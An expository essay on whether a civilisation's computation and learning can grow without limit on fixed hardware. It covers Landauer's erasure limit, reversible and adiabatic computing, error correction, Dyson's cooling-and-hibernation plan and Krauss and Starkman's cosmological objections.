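# Whether Computation Can Grow Without Limit on a Fixed Amount of Hardware

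## What "unbounded growth in computation" can mean

A computer stores information in the arrangement of its parts and computes by changing that arrangement step by step, according to rules. This takes matter, energy and time. Physicists have derived limits on how much computing a given quantity of matter or energy can support. Some have applied those limits to the very distant future, asking whether a civilisation could go on thinking forever and what resources it would need.

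One possible answer is that it need never own more than it has now. A machine of fixed size that never stops performs an unlimited number of operations, so a civilisation with enough computers could stop building them and keep growing in learning and wisdom just by letting them run. Fixed hardware, in this context, is a stock of matter serving as processors and memory. Its owners may repair or rearrange it, but they do not add to it. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

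1. Fixed hardware can go on running without end.
2. For as long as it runs, it adds to the computation it has performed.
3. More computation allows more learning.
4. Therefore learning can grow without end, with no more matter.

The claim that hardware can run forever is about physics, and it may be false because machines wear out and energy supplies run down. If it is true, step 2 follows by definition, because the total amount of computation performed grows as long as the hardware keeps computing. But the learning in step 3 is what a civilisation has at a particular time, and that can stay the same while the total grows. Imagine an immortal diarist with a single hundred-page notebook, who erases old pages to make room for new ones. She will eventually have written a million pages, but the notebook will still have a hundred. Those pages may be far better than the original hundred if she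 has been revising, but we can't infer from the amount she has written how much better they will be or how long they can keep improving.

### Bits, operations and energy

A bit is a part of a machine that can be in either of two conditions, written 0 and 1. A state is one setting of all the machine's bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so two bits allow four (00, 01, 10, 11), three allow eight, and N allow 2^N. Three hundred bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

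An operation is one elementary change to the bits, though authors count operations differently. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) strictly defines an operation as an event that sets one two-valued part of a physical system to a value specified in advance, whatever its previous value. By this definition, a logic gate that overwrites its output performs one operation, and an ordinary addition consists of many. The definition also covers chemistry. A ribosome, the structure in a living cell that assembles proteins, selects one of 20 amino acids at each step, which counts as log₂ 20, or about 4.32, operations. All of these operations destroy the old value. Reversible computing avoids this by using only steps that the machine could undo, which greatly affects energy use.

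Energy is the ability to do something and is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used and is measured in watts, or joules per second. Penn State's teaching page *Unit Conversion* puts a person's average use at about 100 watts, which is 8.6 million joules a day. A limit on power differs from a limit on energy, because a 100-watt supply that lasts forever delivers infinite energy, while a small battery can deliver great power for an instant.

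Temperature reflects how vigorously a body's particles jostle at random. Boltzmann's constant, k, relates temperature in kelvin to energy in joules. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is roughly 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Random jostling can drive a machine only if something colder is nearby. A hot coal in a cold room can run a small engine, but the engine stops once the coal and the room reach the same temperature, even though no energy has vanished. A computer uses up free energy, the portion of energy that can still do work. The least heat that erasing a bit releases, called the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature, so a colder machine can in principle erase bits using less energy.

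### Four quantities that might grow

Take a machine with 10¹⁵ bits of memory, which is 125 terabytes, performing 10¹⁸ operations a second without interruption.

| Running time | Operations so far | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1 million years | 3.2 × 10³¹ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹² years | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |

The machine's cumulative computation, the total number of operations it has performed, grows in proportion to time. Its rate of computation and its memory capacity, the number of bits it can hold at once, never change. If the machine stored one bit from every operation, it would fill its memory in a thousandth of a second. After that, it could store new bits only by overwriting old ones, and any further progress would have to come from better use of the same bits.

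People disagree about which of these quantities matters. In an online exchange quoted in *Re: LANL Abstract* (Finney, 2002), Robert Bradbury wrote, "I can live without infinite memory"; he worried much more about a shortage of processor cycles. Hal Finney doubted that anyone could really live that way, since a machine with finite memory eventually repeats itself. Dyson, a physicist who worked out how life might survive in an ever-expanding universe, shared the doubt. In *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979), he wanted his descendants to have an endless subjective lifetime and an endlessly growing memory, and treated these as separate problems needing separate solutions.

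A fourth quantity is the quality of what the machine stores, and it is by far the hardest to define. Charles Bennett proposed measuring it by logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer would need to produce an object from a nearly shortest description of it. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. Coin tosses are also shallow because they have no short description, so the computer can simply copy them out. The second million digits of pi might be deep, though no one has proved it. The amount of information does not work as a measure because, as Bennett (1994) points out in *Complexity in the Universe*, a string of coin tosses contains as much information as a string of its length can, yet nobody would call it organised. Free energy fails too, since a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body.

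Bennett later defined a "wise" object, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), as a deep object that makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. An efficient device for answering a whole class of hard problems would be wise in this sense. This is at least part of what one might hope a civilisation would accumulate, though the definition leaves out any judgement about which problems are worth solving.

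Depth also differs from learning about the outside world. Finney (1999), in *Re: Cold and Dark?*, imagined an infinitely powerful but sealed computer, started on a finite program. It could run forever, but its initial information would determine everything it did. Finney was not sure that this was a real limitation, because such a program might still pass through endless new states. Still, "more learning" could mean either working out the consequences of old data or taking in new data, and a sealed machine can do only the first.

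Economists also use "growth" to mean an increase in value. In *Limits To Growth*, an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, one writer argues that growth must slow once people have learned everything worth knowing about arranging atoms. The other replies that "Economics is about value, not matter" and that simulated worlds could keep getting more valuable. But on fixed hardware, the value has to attach to something the machine holds or does, so its growth still depends on the quantities above.

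### Rising forever and passing every ceiling

A quantity can increase at every step without ever becoming large. In the sequence 1 − 1/n, which begins 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, each term is larger than the one before, but none reaches 1. Mathematicians call an increasing sequence unbounded if, for any chosen number, some term is larger. The sequence n is unbounded and grows quickly. The logarithm of n is also unbounded but grows extremely slowly. In base 10, it reaches 6 when n is a million and 12 only when n is a trillion.

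All three patterns occur in the machine above. Let n be the number of years it has run.

| Years | Total work, in units of one year's work (n) | Bits needed to write down the number of operations (grows like log n) | Share of the work done after year one (1 − 1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 0 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 105 | 0.999999 |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 125 | 0.999999999999 |

If a civilisation's learning followed the last column, it would make progress every year forever, but all its progress after the millionth year would amount to one millionth of the ceiling. This is bounded growth, and the argument's conclusion could mean either this or unbounded growth.

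The total work is unbounded, but its percentage growth falls each year, from 100 per cent in the second year to 0.0001 per cent in the year after the millionth. Growth at a steady percentage would require the rate of computation to keep rising, and in this machine the rate is constant.

An unbounded total eventually exceeds every finite number, however enormous. The machine would need about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years to perform 10¹⁰⁰ operations. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that clever use of our universe might yield about that many computations in all. He adds that 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ would require outrunning the decay of protons, which every atom contains, and the second law of thermodynamics, by which free energy runs down.

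### Quantities with finitely many values

A score based on the state of a digital memory cannot follow even the modest pattern of 1 − 1/n forever, because that sequence takes infinitely many values as it rises toward 1. A memory of three bits has eight states, so any score that depends only on its state takes at most eight values and can rise at most seven times without falling. With N bits, the maximum is 2^N − 1 rises. This holds whether the score measures knowledge, logical depth or the beauty of the stored poems.

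Cumulative computation can grow without limit on fixed hardware because it depends on the machine's history, not just its current state. Two identical machines can be in the same state when one has run for a second and the other for a trillion years. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits of memory cannot count its own operations correctly forever, since a counter using all of that memory would overflow at 2 to the power 10¹⁵.

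That number has about 300 trillion digits, however, while the count of operations after 10¹² years has only 38 digits. Because memory is finite, there must be a last improvement, but we can infer almost nothing from this about when it will come. Other limits could easily come first.

Part of the confusion may come from computer science, whose standard model of a computer, the Turing machine, has an unlimited memory tape. Princeton's lecture notes *5.3 Universality* suggest that students who are uneasy about infinity imagine a service contract that lets them order more memory whenever they run short. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020) notes that a machine with a finite tape is just as powerful as the standard model if it can add more tape when needed. Fixed hardware can't add memory. Theorems about what a computer can do in unlimited time often assume that it can,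 even when they are used to argue that computation can grow without more hardware.

Dyson accepted that a society with finite material resources can build only a finite digital memory, so he suggested using analog memory, which stores information in a continuous quantity such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, an observer could measure this angle to more and more digits, and the memory's capacity would grow as the logarithm of time without any added parts.

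### What each resource limits

A civilisation's resources for computing are mass, power and the total energy it can use over all time. In each column of the table below, one of these is limited and the other two are plentiful. The entries show whether a quantity can still grow without bound, and "open" means the answer depends on physics or engineering, not just on definitions.

| | Limited mass | Limited power | Limited total energy |
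|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative computation | Yes, if the machine can last forever (open) | Yes | Open |
| Rate of computation | No | No for operations that erase data at a fixed temperature; open for reversible ones | Open |
| Memory capacity | No if digital; open if analog | Yes, at a limited pace | Open |
| Quality of what is stored | No if digital, but the height of the ceiling is open | Open | Open |

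Limited mass caps the rate of computation because mass is a form of energy, and the energy a system contains sets a maximum number of operations per second, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe*. Limited power also caps the rate if every operation requires some minimum energy. The most operations a civilisation can sustain each second is then its power divided by that minimum. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* distinguishes the two limits, using mass to limit reversible steps and power to limit irreversible operations.

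Not every entry in the total energy column is "no", because a finite store of energy can supply infinitely many operations if each uses a small enough share. If the first operation uses half a unit of energy, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, the machine never uses more than one unit however long it runs. Dyson proposed that life could do something similar by growing colder and hibernating for longer and longer stretches. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disagree, arguing in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no finite system can perform an infinite number of computations, and in *Universal Limits on Computation* that any computer in our universe has a finite future capacity. If they are right, cumulative computation has a limit too, and the argument fails at its first step.

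Reversible computing would ease the energy problem without removing it. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilisation computing reversibly might have little need to gather energy, though it might still need matter to process and store information. It would also have to perform some irreversible operations to create new memory and correct errors. A civilisation with fixed hardware can do without new memory, but to run forever it must keep correcting errors, so it will go on needing some free energy.

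## The energy a fixed computer needs to keep running

A computer running at constant power P uses P × t of energy in time t, so its total use grows without limit even if the computer never gets bigger. At one megawatt, it uses 3.2 × 10¹³ joules a year. A kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy would run it for about 2,850 years, and fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases less than 1 per cent of that energy. A civilisation that stopped adding processors would therefore still have to keep collecting fuel or sunlight, unless it could reduce its power use towards zero. How far it can reduce its power use depends on which parts of computing need energy.

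### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, answered much of the question of how much energy a fixed computer needs to keep running. He argued from the fact that the basic laws of physics never turn two different arrangements of particles into the same one. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because both 0 and 1 become 0.

Suppose that W microscopic arrangements of the bit's atoms count as a 0 and another W count as a 1. Before the erasure the bit has 2W possible arrangements, and afterwards it has only W. Different starting arrangements must lead to different final ones, so the number of possible arrangements of the surroundings has to double. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by k ln 2. At temperature T, this takes kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit. Bennett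 (2003) writes in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that the entropy need not leave as heat, since a machine could scramble some other part of its surroundings instead. But fixed hardware has a limited number of parts to scramble.

Erasing a bit at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erases 10²⁰ bits a second at that temperature therefore needs at least 0.29 watts for as long as it runs. That is about 9 million joules a year, roughly what a person's body uses in a day, and over a trillion years it equals the energy in 100 kilograms of matter. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. Only very slow erasure comes close to the limit, and faster erasure takes more energy.

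Some philosophers of physics reject Landauer's principle. Orly Shenker argues that a computer following a fixed program from a known start never merges two states, because only one of them occurs. Bennett replies that the energy is wasted anyway. A mechanism that can reset either value must at some moment remove the barrier between them, and the bit then spreads into twice the space without doing any work, like a gas leaking into an empty chamber. The mechanism has to use energy to squeeze it back. John Earman and John Norton object that the principle isn't independent of the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett largely agrees, but this means that erasing a bit without using energy would require breaking the second law.

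Shenker's observation implies that if the states a computation visits form a single unbranched chain, a programmer can rewrite the computation so that it never merges states.

### Computing without erasing

Ordinary arithmetic discards information. Given only the answer 4, nobody can tell whether the machine added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Landauer saw that a machine could keep a record of everything it would otherwise discard, but he concluded that this would not help, because the record would fill the memory and clearing it would use the energy saved.

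In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) showed how a computer can clear the record of its steps without erasing it. The machine records its steps as it computes the answer, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards to clear the record.

| | Working memory | History | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Input | Blank | Blank |
| After computing | Answer | Record of every step | Blank |
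| After copying | Answer | Record of every step | Answer |
| After running backwards | Input | Blank | Answer |

In principle, copying the answer uses no energy, because the machine adds it to a register that holds zero, and subtracting it would reverse the addition. As the machine then runs backward, each entry in the history identifies the step to undo, and undoing that step blanks the entry. The machine finishes with its original input, one copy of the answer and the rest of its memory blank.

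This takes about twice as long as the ordinary computation, and the history needs one entry per step. The history is a serious problem on fixed hardware, since it would fill the memory of the example machine in the previous section almost at once. Bennett suggests splitting a long job into segments, running each one forwards and backwards before starting the next, and keeping only a snapshot of the memory between segments. A job with n steps and a working memory of s squares then needs about 2√(ns) squares of temporary storage. For a trillion steps and a million squares of working memory, this is two billion squares, compared with a trillion for the simple method. The time doubles again, because the machine also has to go back and clear the snapshots.

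The same method lets a machine reuse the space used by old answers. If it still has the input, it can compute an answer again, subtract the new copy from the old one, and then uncompute the new copy. So a machine need not spend energy to clear anything that it can compute again.

### Less heat at lower speed

A computer that avoids erasure also avoids the minimum energy loss per erased bit, but something still has to drive the computation forwards. Bennett's model for this was the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Molecules jostle at random, so the enzyme can move either way along the strand, but a slight chemical imbalance makes forward steps more common than backward ones. If each forward step dissipates an energy ε smaller than kT, a computer built this way advances at Gε/kT steps a second, where G is the rate at which forward reactions occur. If it dissipates a hundredth of kT per step,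 for example, it advances at G/100 steps a second.

Halving the speed halves the energy per step, and since there are half as many steps each second, the power falls to a quarter. Suppose a machine with unlimited time runs at half its first year's speed in the second year, a third in the third year, and so on. The total work, as a multiple of the first year's work, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The total energy, as a multiple of the first year's energy, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65. The machine would therefore need only a finite amount of energy for an unlimited amount of computation, even at a constant temperature.

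After a million years the machine would have done only about 14 years' worth of work at its original speed. Bennett also adds a small amount of energy at the end of each job, because a weakly driven machine tends to drift back from its final state. When each step uses a hundredth of kT, holding the machine in that state with about 95 per cent probability takes another 5.7 kT. One endless computation could avoid this, but an endless series of separate computations would need the extra energy each time one finished. More importantly, the calculation assumes that nothing ever goes wrong.

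Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer whose signals are billiard balls that bounce off fixed walls and one another. If the collisions are perfect, it runs at full speed without dissipating any energy. But each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, calculates that an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would make the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect balls, the changing gravity from turbulence in nearby stars would ruin the computation within a few hundred collisions. The machine could keep correcting the balls' paths, but the corrections would dissipate energy.

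### Chips that recover energy

Living cells come much closer to the Landauer limit than computers do. According to Bennett, copying genetic information or building proteins dissipates 20 to 100 kT for each unit added. A nerve cell, which is far larger than a molecule, dissipates much more, about 10¹¹ kT each time it fires.

An ordinary chip stores a 1 by charging a small part of a circuit and a 0 by draining it, and the drained energy turns into heat. Saving this energy requires both reversible programming and a chip that raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so that less heat forms in the wires, and returns the charge to a power supply that can reuse it. Engineers call such circuits adiabatic. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing them, explains that charge can flow back only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit uncomputes its state.

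Vaire Computing, a London company, has built a test chip of this kind called Ice River. In an August 2025 test, it used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Its power supply repeatedly moves energy into the logic and back out. The company describes Ice River as the first chip to combine such a supply with reversible logic on one piece of silicon.

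Vaire measures its progress by a recovery factor, which its *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a chip with factor R recovers 1 − 1/R of its energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in EE Times, gives Ice River a factor of 1.41 (29 per cent recovered) for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 (44 per cent) for a simple bank of capacitors. The figure for the adding circuit is more relevant, because capacitors alone don't compute anything, and it agrees well with the saving in Science News.

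Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, or half the energy. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire expected its technology to halve the electricity needed for many computations, though nobody had independently verified this at the time. Vaire may be able to improve on its first chip. Its co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the power supply and deliberately left the logic simple and unoptimised.

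Some designs could save much more energy. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulates adiabatic circuits that, at reduced frequencies, use as little as about one-fifth of the energy of conventional ones. The design in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would be a recovery factor of 30.

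Even these use far more energy than the Landauer limit. The 16-nanometre simulation gives energy multiplied by delay for its simplest gate. If the delay is one clock period, the gate uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle, some 34,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, not counting the wiring and memory of a complete computer. Today's machines could therefore become thousands of times more efficient while still erasing bits in the ordinary way. For now, reversible logic is useful mainly because it lets a circuit recover its electrical energy, rather than because it avoids the Landauer limit.

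In 2022 Earley calculated how the heat from a reversible computer falls as the computer runs more slowly. Companies hope to make up the lost speed by using more chips, and Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains that running each chip slowly saves more energy than the extra chips use. A civilisation that has stopped adding hardware can't make up the speed this way, so it has to accept slower computation in return for lower power. Reversible circuits also take up extra space on the chips it already has.

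### Making room for new observations

If engineers solved all these problems and built a perfectly reversible machine, it could clear its own intermediate results without dissipating energy, because it could work them out again. It could not clear observations of the outside world this way unless they were predictable.

Erasing memory takes energy. Physicists learned this from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches individual molecules and uses what it sees to extract work from a gas at a single temperature. Bennett argues that the demon can measure reversibly, by copying what it sees into blank memory, but must expend energy to erase the old record and make room for the next one. For decades, many physicists had thought that measurement itself must take enough energy to preserve the second law of thermodynamics.

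If a machine receives 10⁹ unpredictable bits a second from a telescope and can't compress them, it will fill a blank memory of 10¹⁵ bits in less than 12 days. After that, it must erase an old bit to store each new one. At room temperature this erasure needs only about 3 × 10⁻¹² watts, but the machine must have that power for as long as it keeps observing.

Blank memory is a kind of fuel. A row of zeros can absorb entropy as it becomes random, and a suitable engine could use this to turn heat into work. However, at room temperature, 125 terabytes of zeros can provide only about three millionths of a joule.

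### Correcting errors

Faults occur even in a sealed machine that takes in no new data. Heat, radiation and defects occasionally flip a bit, and a machine that runs for trillions of years has to handle even very rare errors.

A simple way to correct errors is to store three copies of each bit and take a majority vote. The machine then changes both 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, so the correction merges different states. A reversible machine can avoid this only by recording which copy was wrong. These records are as unpredictable as the faults, so the machine can't uncompute them, and they gradually fill its memory.

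Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues prove in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that no arrangement of reversible gates can stop noise from destroying a computer's information. In their model, every bit flips with probability p at each time step, all the inputs are present at the start, and every gate is reversible. They measure information by how far the machine's bits are from fair coin tosses. The gates can move this information but can't increase it, and each round of noise leaves at most (1 − 2p)² of it. With a 1 per cent chance of error, at most 96 per cent survives each step. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits would have less than one bit of information left after about 850 steps.

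Better components only postpone this. If the chance of error were one in 10¹⁵ and the machine took 10⁹ steps a second, the same bound would fall below one bit after about 100 days. Fixed hardware also lacks room for many spare copies. Aharonov and colleagues show that a noisy reversible circuit can work if it starts with enough copies, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their construction, each round of voting leaves only a third of the copies usable. A machine that devoted all 10¹⁵ of its bits to copies of a single bit would run out after 31 rounds.

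The theorem depends on all inputs arriving at the start. If the machine can bring in fresh bits set to zero as it runs, it can correct errors and compute as well as any other machine. Quantum computers also need fresh bits to correct errors. But once fixed hardware has used its blank memory, it can get more zeros only by resetting old bits, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

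Correcting errors in stored data could take very little energy. If each of 10¹⁵ stored bits flipped on average once in a thousand years, there would be about 32,000 errors a second, and recording the position of each would take about 50 bits. Erasing those records at room temperature needs at least about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Over a trillion years this adds up to about 140,000 joules, which a person uses in 24 minutes. An active computer would need more, since its gates also make mistakes, and real equipment would use far more than the theoretical minimum.

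Correcting these errors takes little energy, but it undermines the plan of running ever more slowly on a finite supply. Stored bits keep flipping at the same rate however slowly the machine computes, so the energy needed for corrections doesn't shrink from year to year as the energy for computing does. At a constant temperature, any finite supply eventually runs out. In colder surroundings, each erasure would take less energy and heat would cause fewer errors, so a machine might make a finite supply last if its surroundings kept cooling.

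## Whether the universe can supply that energy forever

Space is filled with the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature is now 2.7 kelvin, and it falls as the expansion of the universe stretches the radiation's waves. A computer that sheds its heat into this background today could in principle erase bits with about a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature, and a later computer could use less. Whether a finite store of energy can last forever depends on how fast the energy needed to erase a bit falls.

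Suppose the temperature falls as t^−p, where t is the age of the universe, and a machine erases bits at a constant rate. The power it uses then also falls as t^−p, so the total energy it uses is finite only if p is greater than 1.

The background temperature is inversely proportional to the size of the universe, so p depends on how the universe expands. If the universe has just enough matter to keep slowing the expansion without ever reversing it, distances grow as t^(2/3) and p is 2/3. If it has less matter, the expansion settles to a steady speed and p is 1. Both values are too low, so in either universe a machine that erases at a constant rate will exhaust any finite store of energy.

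The machine can perform infinitely many erasures on a finite amount of energy if it keeps slowing down, provided the cooling never stops and the machine can get rid of its heat. If the energy per erasure falls as t^−p and the rate of erasure falls as t^−q, the power falls as t^−(p+q). The number of erasures is unlimited if q is no more than 1, and the total energy is finite if p + q is greater than 1. With p at 2/3 and q at 1/2, for example, the number of erasures grows as the square root of t while the total energy stays finite.

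### Dyson's plan

In 1979, Dyson worked out how living things might slow down in this way. He imagined copying a creature, quantum state by quantum state, with every energy reduced by, say, half, and putting the copy in surroundings at half the temperature. Halving every energy in a quantum system halves the speed at which it changes. Dyson's "biological scaling hypothesis" is that the copy would be alive and have the same experiences as the original, only half as fast.

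The hypothesis compares differently built snakes, each adapted to its own temperature. It doesn't describe a single snake getting cold, because that snake's metabolism falls much faster than its temperature. Nobody can test the hypothesis at present. It also assumes that consciousness depends on a creature's structure and not on the substance of its body. If consciousness needs flesh and blood, it needs warmth, and a galaxy will eventually run out of free energy to provide it.

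Dyson measured subjective time in moments of consciousness. At 300 kelvin a person has about one a second, and at 3 kelvin the equivalent creature would have one every 100 seconds. Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, which Dyson called the creature's complexity. He put it at about 10²³ bits for a person and 10³³ bits for humanity. The energy used in each moment and the number of moments per second are both proportional to temperature, so power is proportional to the square of the temperature. A person gives off 200 watts, so the equivalent creature at 3 kelvin would need 0.02 watts.

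A society could have infinite subjective time on a finite amount of energy by cooling down, if it did not have to get rid of its waste heat. With its temperature falling as t^−a, its subjective time would be infinite for any a up to 1, and its total energy use would be finite for any a above 1/2. But in empty space it can shed heat only by radiation, and Dyson proved that the most power a given number of electrons can radiate falls as the cube of the temperature. When the temperature halves, the society produces a quarter as much heat, but the most it can radiate falls to an eighth.

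The society therefore overheats below some minimum temperature, which is 10⁻²¹ kelvin if it has a billion electrons per bit of complexity. At that temperature, a society as complex as humanity would use only about 10⁻³⁵ watts, but using that much power forever would take an infinite amount of energy.

Dyson proposed that the society hibernate. It wakes for a while, then sleeps at a much lower temperature while its radiator continues to shed the heat from the last active period. If the share of time it spends awake also falls as t^−a, its average heat production falls as the cube of the temperature, and the radiator can shed all of it. Subjective time then accumulates at a rate proportional to t^−2a, and the society uses energy at a rate proportional to t^−3a. Total subjective time is infinite if 2a is at most 1, and total energy use is finite if 3a is more than 1, so any a between 1/3 and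 1/2 satisfies both conditions.

Dyson used 3/8 as an example. With that value, subjective time grows as the fourth root of t, and power falls as t^(−9/8), just fast enough to keep the total energy used finite.

| Age of the universe (present = 1) | Temperature in kelvin | Share of time awake | Average power (present = 1) | Subjective time (present = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
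| 10⁴ | 9.5 | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 100 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0003 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 |

A society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to live like this forever. Dyson compared this with what the sun radiates in eight hours, but at its output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the sun radiates that much in about four and a half hours. The society would use half the energy by the time the universe was 256 times its present age, and the other half would last forever.

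Dyson's plan needs no new matter, since the number of electrons in the radiator stays the same, but it requires a universe that expands forever and keeps cooling. Dyson found that in a collapsing universe, the background radiation heats up and life would need infinite energy even for a finite subjective lifetime. He also assumed that protons never decay.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

By 1999, observations of distant exploding stars suggested that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that stays the same as space expands. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan fails in such a universe, and probably in any other.

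Dyson had assumed that a society's energy supply is finite. Krauss and Starkman tried to show that it must be, even for a civilisation that keeps building machines to mine the universe. Matter thins out as space expands, so the machines would have to collect it from ever larger volumes. Gravity is the best means of pulling in distant matter, but on large enough scales the expansion overcomes it. Radiation thins out even faster, because each photon also loses energy. In a universe where gravity keeps gathering matter into larger and larger structures, those structures and anyone living in them eventually collapse into black holes. The argument rules out constant power forever, but it doesn't rule out Dyson's plan, which needed only a finite store of energy.

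The minimum temperature is a far more serious limit. Under a cosmological constant, every observer has a horizon, and no new signal from beyond it can ever reach them. By Krauss and Starkman's figures, this horizon is about 18 billion light years away. Quantum theory predicts that the observer also detects radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A radiator can't cool below this temperature, and a refrigerator would use more energy than the extra cooling could save. No one can extract useful work from the radiation either.

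Hibernation doesn't help here. In Dyson's scheme, the energy needed for one moment of consciousness is proportional to complexity times temperature, however long the society sleeps between moments. A minimum temperature therefore sets a minimum energy per moment, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a society as complex as humanity. At that rate, Dyson's 6 × 10³⁰ joules would run out after roughly 2 × 10⁵⁰ moments. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, also conclude that the temperature floor makes Dyson's hibernation unworkable.

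Without a cosmological constant, there is no such temperature floor, but a machine may lose thermal contact with its surroundings. The background thins so quickly that any object will absorb only a finite number of its photons over the rest of time. Dyson's formula for radiating heat also breaks down once the wavelengths become much longer than the radiator, or once the typical thermal energy is smaller than the gaps between the radiator's energy levels. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* points out that a machine never loses contact in this way under a cosmological constant, because the horizon radiation is always there. So a civilisation might face either problem, depending on its universe, but not both.

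Something must also wake the sleepers. An alarm clock that runs through each sleep needs power, and it has a minimum working temperature for the same reason that Dyson's creatures do. Even a clock that needed no power would eventually break, and nobody would be awake to repair it. This argument isn't quite a proof, because infinitely many small risks can add up to a small total risk. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent in the first sleep and halved in each later sleep, the total chance would stay below 2 per cent. To rule this out, Krauss and Starkman would have to argue that a clock made from a finite number of particles can't keep getting more reliable forever. They do argue that its lifetime is limited, because quantum fluctuations will eventually ruin it, even at zero temperature.

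Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is about energy levels. A machine that gives off heat while computing loses energy, so each computation drops it by at least one energy level. It could keep doing this forever on a finite amount of energy only if it had infinitely many levels, spaced closer and closer together near the bottom. According to Krauss and Starkman, no finite system has infinitely many levels, so the machine must eventually reach the lowest one. A perfectly reversible machine could continue without giving off heat, but it would only reshuffle the same data, which they do not count as life.

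### Dyson's reply

Dyson argued with them by email for two years. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), he concludes that both sides may be right, because they assume different things about life. He concedes that digital life can't survive forever. A digital device stores information in states separated by fixed energy gaps, and it freezes when the temperature is far below the gap.

Dyson's alternative comes from *The Black Cloud*, Fred Hoyle's science fiction novel about a living cloud of dust. The cloud's grains interact through electric and magnetic forces, and it processes information through their positions and motions. The cloud expands as it cools, and Dyson calculates that the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. A cloud that becomes 100 times wider has 1,000 times as many states per grain. The cloud would count as fixed hardware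 because the number of grains never changes, but it has no lowest energy level to reach.

This answers the argument about energy levels. It also helps with the difficulty of radiating heat at long wavelengths, which Krauss and Starkman had noted a system could avoid by growing with the universe. But Dyson's reply doesn't address the broken alarm clocks or the minimum temperature. The cloud expands because it cools, so if the temperature stops falling, the cloud stops gaining states. The analog version therefore also has a limit under a cosmological constant.

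### A ceiling of about 10¹²⁰ bits

In 2004, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much information any civilisation could ever process in a universe with a cosmological constant. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, they imagine sending self-copying machines in all directions at almost the speed of light to convert any matter they find completely into radiation and beam it home.

Machines that go further than half the present distance to the horizon can't send anything back, because the expansion carries the returning radiation away faster than it can approach. The civilisation can therefore collect energy from only one-eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, so on average only one-eighth of its energy arrives. Together, these limits mean the civilisation can collect at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon, or about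 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

At the horizon's temperature, the Landauer limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the energy by this gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Leaving the processors where the matter is and sending home only their results would yield about a sixth as many bits, because each processor has a limited time before it loses contact. Krauss and Starkman add that the ceiling would end Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, within 600 years.

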